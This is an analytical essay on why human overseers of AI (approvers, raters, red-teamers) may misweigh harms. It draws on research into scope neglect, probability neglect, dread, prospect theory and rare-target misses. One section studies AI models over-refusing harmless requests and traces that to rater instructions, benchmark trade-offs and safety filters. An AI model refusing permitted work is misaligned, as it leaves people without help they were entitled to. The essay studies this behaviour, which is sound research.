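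A further problem for the numbing view is that feeling does not reliably lead to giving. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 participants. Identifying a child generally made people feel worse but did not make them pledge more. In a study about childhood cancer, people who read a personal letter from parents to their child reported more distress than people who read about a hospital's work, but they pledged less, an average of $56 compared with $71. The donations were hypothetical, which limits what they can show about real giving, but the result still conflicts with Slovic's account, in which feeling drives action. Västfjäll also co-wrote some of the original experiments on numbing, so the findings are unlikely to come from hostility to the theory.

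None of this shows that people respond well to scale. If they give as much for one child as for eight, their elasticity over that range is zero. Hart and colleagues found the same lack of response between one person and millions. In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one but did not reliably donate more. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge that their null result may count as a failure of proportional concern.

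The replications therefore count most against the idea that concern collapses as the number of victims grows. They give little reason to expect an approver to care either less or much more about 2,000 injuries than about one.

### The same lives in a larger camp

The evidence on the preference for saving a larger share is stranger. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two refugee-camp studies by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The table gives partial eta squared for each study and the camp people favoured.

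| Study | Original result | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: water for refugees compared with roads or jobs | .14, small camp | .06, .21 and .13, all large camp |
| Study 2: whether to send a water-purification plane | .55, small camp | .62 and .24, both small camp |

The effect in Study 2 replicated twice, once more strongly than in the original. The effect in Study 1 reversed in three replications. Three reversals in large samples are unlikely to be chance, so the size of the camp probably did matter to participants, but in the opposite direction from the original students. Ziano and colleagues call this sensitization. It is no closer than numbing to judging a programme by the number of lives it saves, since that number is 4,500 in either camp.

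Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including how people compare the programmes, their political ideology and the priority they give to their own country. Competition between programmes seems a plausible partial cause. Participants in Study 1 weighed aid for foreign refugees against roads and jobs at home, and a camp of 250,000 may have looked like the more urgent emergency. Participants in Study 2 judged the aid flight with no domestic programme to compare it with, so they may have paid more attention to the share of the camp that the plane could help.

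If that is right, the form of the decision matters a good deal for overseers. An approver choosing between a safety fix and a new product feature faces a decision more like the one in Study 1, where the numbing result did not hold up, while an approver rating the benefit of a safety fix on its own is closer to Study 2, where it did. The analogy is loose, but it is a reason not to predict from these studies that approvers will always discount a fix because the problem is large.

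### Four patients or six

*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) allows all three effects to be compared on the same scales. In ten studies, 9,187 participants read about medical projects that all cost the same. Those who saw a single project rated it from 0 to 100 and said what percentage of a hypothetical budget it should get. Different groups read about different projects.

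Erlandsson's published averages can be used to test the effect of number alone, although that was not Erlandsson's aim. In six of the studies, one group read about a project that would treat six patients, and another group read about a project that was identical except that it would treat four. The last row of the table shows the average across those six studies.

| What differed | Projects compared | Average rating | Average budget share |
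|---|---|---|---|
| Share saved | 6 of 6 patients, or 6 of 100 | 79 and 44 | 51% and 28% |
| Identification | 3 identified children, or 3 unidentified | 87 and 80 | 59% and 55% |
| Number saved | 6 patients, or 4 | 71 and 68 | 43% and 42% |

The proportion saved had by far the largest effect. Identified children got somewhat higher ratings, but not a statistically reliable difference in budget share. Treating 50 per cent more patients raised the rating by only about three points, implying an elasticity of about 0.1. It raised the budget share by less than half a percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly two points. A proportional increase would have raised the budget share from 42 per cent to about 64.

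Budget shares need not rise in exact proportion to the patients treated, but a project that treats six people for the price of four should surely get more money. On average, participants gave it almost no extra. They had also heard that 20 per cent was the default share, which may have made their answers more alike.

Any argument from charity experiments to AI assumes that people respond to future victims as they do to present ones, and Erlandsson tested this assumption too. One group rated a project for six patients who were already ill at 73, and another rated a project for six patients who would fall ill a year later at 70, a difference too small to be reliable. This mildly supports the comparison with AI, but patients who will certainly fall ill next year are quite different from the possible victims of a system that may never fail.

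People sometimes do give more when the number in need is much larger. In the fifth study by Moche and colleagues, people who were simply asked for a donation pledged an average of $39 towards Christmas gifts for 20 poor children and $75 for 200. Moche and colleagues report no significant difference, but their test used the spread of answers in every group. Some of those groups first said what they would give for one or five children, and a few people in them named enormous sums. When the standard error is calculated from only the two groups being compared, which had about 500 people each, the $36 difference is nearly four times that error.

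People in that study probably did respond to the number of children, with an elasticity of about 0.28. That is well above the bird survey's 0.02 or so, but a tenfold increase in children still did not double the average pledge. Scope neglect has therefore held up better in the replications than the identifiable victim effect, though its strength varies by task.

### What economists dispute about the surveys

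Economists were arguing about flat answers long before psychologists began these replications, with large sums at stake. Exxon, which funded the bird survey, also paid for other research critical of contingent valuation. The State of Alaska paid for a national survey by the economist Richard Carson, Robert Mitchell and colleagues, who estimated the public's loss at about $2.8 billion. Alaska stood to gain if such surveys were sound and Exxon if they were not, so the funding is no reason to prefer either side.

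Carson argues that flat answers are mostly a sign of bad surveys. In Carson's view, a good survey explains exactly what people would get and how they would pay for it, then asks them to vote for or against the plan at a stated price. The bird survey instead asked an open-ended question and used three percentages that all sounded tiny. Carson reviewed other surveys in which separate groups valued different amounts of the same thing, and found that in most of them people offered more for larger amounts.

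Critics reply that this test is too easy, because any detectable rise passes it. Carson and Mitchell's own result on drinking water passes with an elasticity of about 0.2, far below the 1 that proportional concern would produce.

A harder test is whether the values people give to the parts of a plan add up to the value they give to the whole. Suppose one group would pay $30 to protect a lake. A second group, told that this lake is already protected, would pay $25 to protect another. A third group, asked about both lakes together, should then offer about $55. If it offers $35, the answers are inconsistent even though they rose with scale. The test allows for a second lake being worth less than the first, because the second group values it with the first already protected.

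Peter Diamond, Jerry Hausman and colleagues, whose work Exxon also supported, ran a test of this kind on wilderness areas, and the values people gave for the parts added up to more than the value they gave for the whole. Defenders of the surveys can answer that people struggle to imagine that the first area is already protected, so the test partly measures how well they follow an unusual instruction. That is a fair reason not to treat a failed test as proof of weak concern, but it also implies that people's answers depend heavily on how an interviewer sets up the question.

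The two sides' findings have largely compatible implications for AI oversight. Carson's evidence suggests that people with clear information and a concrete decision will usually respond more strongly to larger harms, while the critics' evidence suggests that they will still respond too little. Neither side tested people whose job is to judge harm.

### Whether a flat response can be reasonable

Someone can give much the same answer for a small harm and a large one without misjudging either. They may have a limited budget, be using a scale with no room for a higher answer, or have concluded after reflection that value does not rise in proportion to the number affected. Each explanation fits some overseers much better than others.

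The budget explanation is strong for households. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that money has value only because it is scarce, so people can offer only what their own means allow. This limit kept households in the bird survey from making proportional offers, but it does not explain why the median offer did not rise at all, since many households could presumably have offered a few dollars more.

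The budget explanation does not apply to raters, who spend no money of their own. It also does not apply to red-teamers when they grade a weakness they have already found, though they have limited hours and must decide which dangers to look for. Erlandsson's participants were in a similar position, dividing a budget that was not their own, and the number of patients still barely affected their choices.

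Delay costs the company revenue and loses the approver goodwill, so the delay an approver accepts cannot keep growing in proportion to the harm. Often the approver can only release or block. If two harms both clearly justify blocking, the decision should be the same even when one is a thousand times larger. Responding the same way to harms of different sizes is a problem when the approver lets through a harm large enough to block, or gives two very different dangers the same amount of testing.

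Limited scales are a better excuse for raters, who may have no lower score left for the worst answers. Some of the experiments have the same problem. Majumder and colleagues' participants could not offer eight times $3 because the maximum was $5, and few of Erlandsson's projects could have been rated 50% higher without exceeding 100.

But a ceiling cannot explain all of the flat responses. Ratings of the six-patient projects averaged 71, which left plenty of room for more than a three-point rise. The bird survey and Moche and colleagues' question about Christmas gifts had no upper limit. Even if a ceiling does hide a difference in how raters felt, a developer who trains a model on their scores still gets the same signal from an answer that could injure one person and an answer that could injure thousands.

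The third explanation is that value itself levels off as numbers grow. This can be reasonable for wildlife, as long as the species is safe, but it is much harder to argue that the two-thousandth injured person matters less than the first. Some AI harms do level off, though. If a chatbot reveals someone's password to 1,000 strangers, the harm is probably not 1,000 times that of the first disclosure, because all the disclosures injure the same person. An overseer is right to treat this as less serious than revealing the passwords of 1,000 people.

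Overseers also have less freedom than shoppers to act on unusual values. Their employer asks them to apply a standard, and if it requires attention in proportion to harm, a personal view that large numbers matter less does not excuse departing from it. Ratings that stay flat as the number of victims rises also don't reliably show what people value. In Erlandsson's research, separate groups gave similar ratings to a project that would save one identified patient and one that would save three unidentified patients. When other participants had to choose between the two, only 13 per cent chose to save the one.

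## The view that rare, frightening harms get too much weight

An approver who is numb to large numbers will care too little about a million deaths, but fear may make an approver overreact to a tiny chance of that many deaths. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that strong emotion focuses people on how bad an outcome would be, so its probability affects their reaction far less than it should. At the extreme, they treat a 1 per cent chance of disaster almost as seriously as a 99 per cent chance.

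In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) expect people who ignore probability mainly to overreact, because most terrible events are very unlikely. Ignoring probability could also make people too relaxed about a disaster that is likely. Sunstein and Zeckhauser expect corporations and governments to overreact too, partly because they have to respond to frightened individuals. If this is right, AI overseers will tend to block releases and penalise answers that carry very little risk.

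### Shocks, fines and arsenic

The best-known experiment is in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). People imagined they were due to take part in a study and said how much they would pay to get out of it. Some were told the study carried a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others a chance of losing $20. The table gives the median payments Sunstein reports and the elasticity they imply, meaning the percentage change in payment for a one per cent change in probability.

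| What people paid to avoid | At a 1 per cent chance | At a 99 per cent chance | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 | 0.63 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 | 0.08 |

Sunstein considers the amounts people offered to avoid the $20 loss consistent with the standard theory of rational choice. But a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 is an average loss of 20 cents, and people offered five times that. They overpaid by much more to avoid the shock. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth about $10, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of it is worth about 10 cents, and people offered 70 times that.

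In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues propose that the emotions people have while deciding can drive their choices. A mental picture of an electric shock is equally unpleasant whether the shock is likely or not. In experiments where people waited for a shock, their bodily reactions varied with its strength but not its probability. People can still take probability into account when it doesn't affect their emotions. In a study of risky investments that Sunstein also cites, probability hardly changed how worried people were but did change the price they would pay.

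Rottenstreich and Hsee also predicted that, for pleasant outcomes, people would choose cash over a more emotional prize when either was certain, but choose the emotional prize when the chance of winning was small. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* reports that a large replication project, Many Labs 2, found a very small effect in the opposite direction. The project didn't repeat the shock experiment, so that result may still hold, but the failed replication weakens the theory used to explain it.

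Sunstein's experiment is less convincing than his summary of it. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description and others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". When the risk was ten times as high, the average amount rose from $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. The percentage increase was smaller for the gruesome cancer, as Sunstein predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. In dollars, the two increases were similar ($123 and $108). The highest answer on the form was "$800 or more", so students who started from a higher figure had less room to raise it.

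The experiment does show that a tenfold increase in risk only about doubled the average payment overall, an elasticity of about 0.33. This result doesn't depend on the emotional description.

Some of the largest effects that Sunstein describes come from studies by Peter Sandman and colleagues, who compared people's reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which makes people angry, and from radon, a natural gas that mostly doesn't. People saw the nuclear waste as much more threatening even when the stated risk was the same. Changing the source from radon to nuclear waste raised the perceived threat about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in risk did. When the researchers added comparisons with everyday risks, the effect was still equal to that of about a 2,000-fold increase.

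Sunstein also describes work in which the economist Kip Viscusi gave people one high estimate of a risk and one low one. They gave more weight to the high estimate, whether it came from government or from industry. An approver often has to reconcile conflicting reports too, for instance when an outside tester is worried about a model and the team that built it is not. If Viscusi's result carries over, approvers will tend to give more weight to the more worrying report, whether or not it is the better one.

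### What people dread

Slovic is best known in this debate for arguing that people feel too little about mass death, but his earlier research helps explain why some dangers frighten them so much. *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how well the people exposed could control them. Hazards that people found uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and fatal also tended to arouse dread, and the more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings of risk followed annual deaths more closely than laypeople's did. Out of 30 activities and technologies, students and members of the League of Women Voters rated nuclear power the most dangerous, while experts put it 20th.

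An AI-assisted pandemic has nearly all the qualities on Slovic's list, while a chatbot that gives slightly wrong advice on drug doses has few. Dread should therefore make overseers stricter about the pandemic risk, even if the bad dosing advice would kill more people.

This is compatible with numbing. People can dread a type of event because it could kill a very large number of people, and still react much the same whether the estimate is 100,000 deaths or ten million. In the equation *V* = *k* × *N<sup>e</sup>*, dread would then raise the constant *k*, and numbing would keep the exponent *e* low.

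Dread may also make people undervalue what a technology offers. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) reports two large studies that replicated Finucane and colleagues' finding that people judge a technology less useful when they learn it is riskier. An approver who is frightened of a model might therefore overestimate its risks and underestimate its benefits. The excited approver Yudkowsky had in mind makes the opposite mistake.

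Slovic argues that dread isn't simply an error, because an accident can matter for what people learn from it. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody directly, but it suggested that engineers understood reactors less well than they had thought. The first serious failure in a new kind of AI system could similarly suggest that people understand the system less well than they had thought, and an overseer who reacts strongly to it may be responding to the chance of more failures.

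Sunstein replies that people care about things a death count leaves out, such as whether the victims are poor, but that these values explain only part of the gap between experts and the public. He thinks much of the rest is probability neglect. He later proposed giving more authority over risk to experts who are largely insulated from politics. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected that he was treating disagreements about values as mistakes. An AI company's approvers resemble the experts Sunstein wanted in some ways, but they work for the company whose product they are judging.

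### How much extra weight a small chance gets

In prospect theory, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman quantified how people overweight small chances. The theory claims that people choose between risky options as if they had replaced each probability with a "decision weight". In one of their early questions, 83 per cent of people preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, although the average loss was the same. The theory's basic findings have held up well. IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reports that researchers put 17 of the original questions to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same tendencies on 16.

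In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman gave this formula for the decision weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

Here *p* is the probability, and *δ* sets how far the weight departs from it. When *δ* is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated *δ* at 0.69 for losses.

For a 1-in-1,000 chance, *p*<sup>0.69</sup> is 0.0085 and (1 − *p*)<sup>0.69</sup> is 0.9993. They add up to 1.0078, and raising that to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.0114. Dividing 0.0085 by 1.0114 gives 0.0084, so people treat the chance as if it were about 8 in 1,000.

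| Probability of a loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.84 per cent | 8.4 |
| 1 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 4.0 |
| 10 per cent | 17 per cent | 1.7 |
| 50 per cent | 45 per cent | 0.9 |
| 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 0.95 |

People give too much weight to small chances and slightly too little to large ones. When a probability *p* is very small, its weight is close to *p*<sup>0.69</sup>, so a tenfold fall in probability reduces the weight only about fivefold.

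The formula can be used to test whether overweighting a small probability cancels numbness to size. In the earlier example, a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. Under the formula, an approver treats that chance as about 17 in 10,000, or 17 times too high. If the approver's elasticity for deaths is 0.5, a million deaths get only a thousandth of the weight they would get if each counted as much as a single death. Together, the two errors make the reaction about 60 times too weak. They would cancel only if the elasticity were about 0.8, and the bird survey, the drinking-water study and the more recent charity experiments all produced much lower figures.

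That calculation assumes that people multiply their sense of a harm's size by their sense of its probability. Sunstein thinks they often react to a frightening picture instead of judging either. The calculation also starts from a single certain death, so someone who overreacts to one death would underreact less to a million.

### Why the formula fails at one in a million

At 1 in a million, the formula gives a weight of about 72 in a million. There is little reason to believe this figure, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to the choices of 25 graduate students, who considered probabilities between 1 and 99 per cent. Even the 1-in-1,000 figure is an extrapolation, and 1 in a million is 10,000 times smaller than the lowest probability the students considered.

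Other formulas give very different answers in that range. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed

$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}}$$

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the elasticity. With *α* set to 0.77, this gives almost the same weight as Tversky and Kahneman's formula at 1 per cent. At 1 in a million it gives about 525 in a million, seven times as much. Nobody could choose between the two formulas by looking at how they perform near 1 per cent.

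A smooth curve also probably can't describe how people respond to such small chances. When Kahneman and Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979, they warned that people may either exaggerate a very unlikely event or ignore it. The psychologist Gary McClelland and colleagues found both reactions in a 1993 study of insurance against unlikely losses. Sunstein summarises the result as a threshold probability below which people treat the risk as zero and pay almost nothing, and above which they pay far more than the expected loss.

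An average can hide this split. Suppose seven out of ten approvers ignore a small risk and the other three treat it as ten times its true size. The average reaction is three times as strong as it should be, but most approvers don't react at all. If a single approver makes the decision, that person is more likely to ignore the risk than to exaggerate it.

Many people don't distinguish between very small probabilities. The economist Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found in 2001 that people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each risk was shown to a different group, which had nothing to compare it to and probably just saw it as small. Other studies found a weak response even when the same people saw several risks. In one, people would pay only 20 per cent more for a safety measure that prevented three times as many serious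 injuries. Smith and Desvousges found that people would pay *less* for a larger reduction in the risk of death from hazardous waste.

A flat response like this is an overreaction to the rarest risk and an underreaction to the most common one. Which error matters more depends on the risks an overseer faces, so the flat response alone doesn't support Sunstein and Zeckhauser's prediction that people mostly overreact.

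The risks that people ignore are a particular problem at AI scale. In one study that Sunstein cites, people read that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, that chance adds up to 1 per cent. Sunstein also notes that it may be sensible for one person to ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people face it, a regulator should expect 400 victims. A developer who reads that a model causes serious harm once in a million uses can easily overlook how the harm adds up in the same way.

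### Reading about a risk and living with it

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told people the probabilities. Overseers often have to learn them from the cases they see, which can lead them to give rare harms too little weight instead of too much.

In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues had some students read a description of two gambles. Others learned about the same gambles by pressing two buttons on a screen, as often as they liked, and seeing the outcome each time. In one problem, the students chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Among those who read the description, 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who pressed the buttons.

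The main reason is that people stopped sampling too soon. They typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total. Even someone who spent all 15 presses on the risky gamble would expect to see the large loss 1.5 times on average, but would have a 21 per cent chance of never seeing it and a 55 per cent chance of seeing it at most once. Hertwig and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to the most recent outcomes they had seen, which are unlikely to include a rare event.

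These experiments used far higher probabilities than those of most serious AI harms, so they are a mild test. The rater in the earlier example would usually go years without seeing a 1-in-a-million failure. That experience would suggest that the risk is zero, even if the rater had no tendency to miss rare failures when they appear.

Experience can also make people overreact briefly after something goes wrong. Sunstein notes that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then falls steadily as memories fade, though the underlying risk doesn't follow that pattern. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he suggests using this tendency to counter neglect, by reminding people of cases in which things went wrong.

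### A 5 per cent chance or 1 in 15 million

Whether someone overreacts to a catastrophic risk depends on how likely they think it is, and people's estimates are very unstable. The clearest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. It brought together specialists in fields such as AI and biology with "superforecasters", who had good records of predicting events over a year or two. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic and that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

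The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave estimates in the same range as the specialists and superforecasters. It then asked people from the same sample again in a different format. They saw examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss and 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction as "1 in X".

| Group | Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | Median chance of extinction caused by AI |
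|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 6 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Graduates asked for a percentage | 5 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Superforecasters | 1 per cent | 0.38 per cent |
| Graduates asked for odds, with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' estimate of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of 750,000 when the form of the question changed. With a world population of eight billion, a 5 per cent chance means 400 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 15 million means about 530. Anyone who based a decision on these numbers would reach opposite conclusions depending on which form of the question they used.

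The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, discusses the result in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He suspects that many people who give a low percentage don't distinguish 2 per cent from 1 in 300,000. He mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15 per cent.

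But the lower figures are not necessarily better, because examples with tiny probabilities may encourage people to give tiny answers. When the institute removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one left, which suggests that they meant "very unlikely" and had no particular number in mind. The survey also changed the examples and switched from percentages to odds at the same time, so it's unclear how much each change mattered.

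Examples can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000. One guess proves little, but it illustrates how researchers can check such methods on risks of known size, which they cannot do for extinction.

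When an AI overseer without training or data gives a probability of a few per cent, they may only mean "unlikely". A company that asks approvers for a percentage and then multiplies it by the number of possible deaths could greatly exaggerate a risk. If it instead gives them a scale full of tiny odds, it could make the same risk look negligible.

#### Whether experts make the same mistake

Karger said in 2024 that the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tried the odds format on specialists or superforecasters. The effect would probably be smaller for both, because many of the specialists had thought about these risks for years and already had a number in mind, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The graduates were also much less accurate on short-term questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts the average graduate at about the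 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

Still, a much smaller effect could matter. If the format lowered the specialists' answers by a factor only a thousandth as large as it did for the graduates, their 6 per cent would become about 1 in 12,500. That risk of human extinction would still be far too high to ignore, but the difference would change many decisions about how much to spend on prevention.

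The specialists may also have been unusually worried to begin with. According to a discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. About half of the specialists also dropped out. By contrast, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that US voters considered existential risks from AI more likely than AI experts did. Whether experts appear more or less worried than the public therefore depends on which experts a study asks. (Both groups in that study rated such risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones but as having a larger impact, so they did not ignore probability altogether.)

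Track records don't settle who is right either. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions, and people who had done well on them were no more or less worried about extinction than people who had done badly. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems did so in July that year. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of how fast AI will improve, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely a more capable AI is to kill people.

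### Models that refuse harmless requests

AI models sometimes refuse safe requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Developers call this over-refusal. If a model learned this caution from human raters, the raters may be overreacting to anything that sounds dangerous.

There is some direct evidence that raters contributed. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an earlier model that often refused to answer controversial questions, and attributes this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests. But fear is only one possible reason they did so. Anthropic had asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and a rater who has to pick the less harmful of two answers will usually pick a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) likewise names unclear instructions to raters as a source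 of unwanted behaviour, including refusals of innocent requests.

More recent evidence points mostly to causes other than the raters' feelings. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025) tested models on harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. Models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more of these harmless ones too. One would expect this if models cannot reliably tell the two apart and developers have to choose how strict to be, even if raters judged every example correctly.

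How developers frame the task also matters. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI explain that earlier training taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. This works badly for questions that have both innocent and dangerous uses. They instead trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that was still safe, and report that it became safer on such questions and more helpful. A model that can only comply fully or refuse will refuse many people it could have partly helped, even if its raters are calm about the risks.

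Some refusals come from filters that don't rely on raters' scores. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic trained them largely on examples that a model wrote from a set of rules. The filters raised the share of real requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05 per cent of real requests. At two billion requests a day, that would still be a million refusals a day.

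A million refusals a day is not necessarily an overreaction. If a serious harm is as bad as a million needless refusals, refusing is the right choice whenever the chance of harm is above about 1 in a million, even though nearly everyone refused will be harmless. To show that raters overreact, an experimenter would have to vary how frightening a request sounds separately from how likely it is to cause harm. If raters' scores followed how frightening the request sounded and barely responded to the likelihood of harm, that would be probability neglect. Refusal rates are weak evidence of probability neglect because they depend on both factors and on the developer's own choices.

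### When to expect each error

The evidence for overreaction is strongest when people read about a specific, frightening harm with a probability of around 1 per cent or more. The closest case among overseers is an approver who has just read a vivid report on how a model might help someone build a weapon. The approver may demand more safeguards than the risk justifies, especially if reports conflict and the alarming one gets the most attention. Incentives could reduce this overreaction. Sunstein and Zeckhauser expect people to overreact when they can get credit for acting, but an approver who delays a profitable product may be blamed instead.

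As the stated probability of a harm falls towards 1 in a million, it becomes hard to predict whether an approver will treat the risk as zero or greatly exaggerate it. The same person may do either, depending on whether the report gives a percentage, odds or a comparison with lightning. Approvers are most likely to treat the risk as zero when the harm lacks the qualities people dread, as with small, scattered injuries that add up over billions of uses.

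Raters are likely to neglect most rare harms, because they learn about them from long runs of safe answers. But they may still overreact to a single answer that sounds dangerous. A rater can therefore penalise an answer to a harmless question about poisons and also be unaware that one answer in a million is injuring people.

Red-teamers look for failures on purpose, so one who breaks a model several times a week may come to think that it fails far more often than it does in ordinary use. If repeated attacks fail, the same person may conclude too quickly that the model is safe.

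## The view that attention fails before feeling does

On the attention view, oversight usually fails because overseers don't notice the harm, so they can neither overreact to it nor feel numb about it. An approver who would be horrified to delete a company's customer database might still approve a command that does so, because it is the sixtieth request of the afternoon and the first 59 were harmless.

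Overseers are prone to lapses of attention because they inspect many cases, very few of which are harmful. If the attention view is right, they will miss large harms about as often as small ones. To an outsider, this looks just like scope neglect, even if the overseers would have cared a great deal about the larger harms had they noticed them.

### Missing what is rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

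Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Rarity raised people's threshold, the amount of evidence they want before reporting a target, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. It had no reliable effect on their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a target from everything else. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that journals favoured striking results.

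A higher threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. In signal detection theory, the framework behind this distinction, an inspector who wants to keep the total cost of errors as low as possible should flag a case when

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{harmful})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Here *x* is what the inspector sees, *p* is the share of cases that are harmful, and each *C* is how bad that kind of error is. If half the cases are harmful and both errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is 1, so the inspector should flag anything that looks more like a harmful case than a harmless one. If only 1 per cent are harmful, the right-hand side rises to 99, and the inspector should require much stronger evidence before flagging a case. But if, at that same rate, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side falls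 back to 1.

Missing a larger harm does more damage, so the threshold for flagging a case should fall as the potential harm grows, just as it should rise when harm is rarer. An overseer who adjusts for rarity but not for size will miss too much. This makes the attention and numbing views harder to tell apart, because an overseer's threshold could be too high after a long run of harmless cases or because the overseer gives too little weight to the damage a miss would do.

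People do respond to the consequences of a miss to some extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe says that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this part of their behaviour, and that reminding themselves that the search is important doesn't fix it.

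### Radiologists at work

Radiologists have much more reason than laboratory volunteers to care whether they miss a target. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the researchers added them slowly enough that cancer still appeared in only about 1 per cent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, with cancer in half the cases, and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

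The two settings differed in more than rarity, since one was the radiologists' real job and the other was obviously an experiment. One would expect that difference to make them more careful at work, but they were less careful there.

The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly at work. If their threshold alone had changed, the share of healthy cases they wrongly flagged should have fallen from 27 per cent to about 10 per cent, by the standard formulas, but it fell only to 20 per cent. There were only 50 healthy cases, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

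### Hasty answers and wandering minds

Some people who miss a rare target have seen it. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let half of their participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2 per cent of the images contained a target, people without the key missed 31 per cent of targets, while people with it missed 27 per cent before corrections and 10 per cent after. They had often noticed the target just after pressing "absent" out of habit.

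The experiment had only ten people in each group. Fleck and Mitroff expected that radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, would not make this kind of mistake. But Evans and colleagues later found that rarity had a large effect on radiologists too, so haste can't explain every case. It may explain more of the mistakes made by approvers, who can dismiss a request with a single keystroke and often can't take it back.

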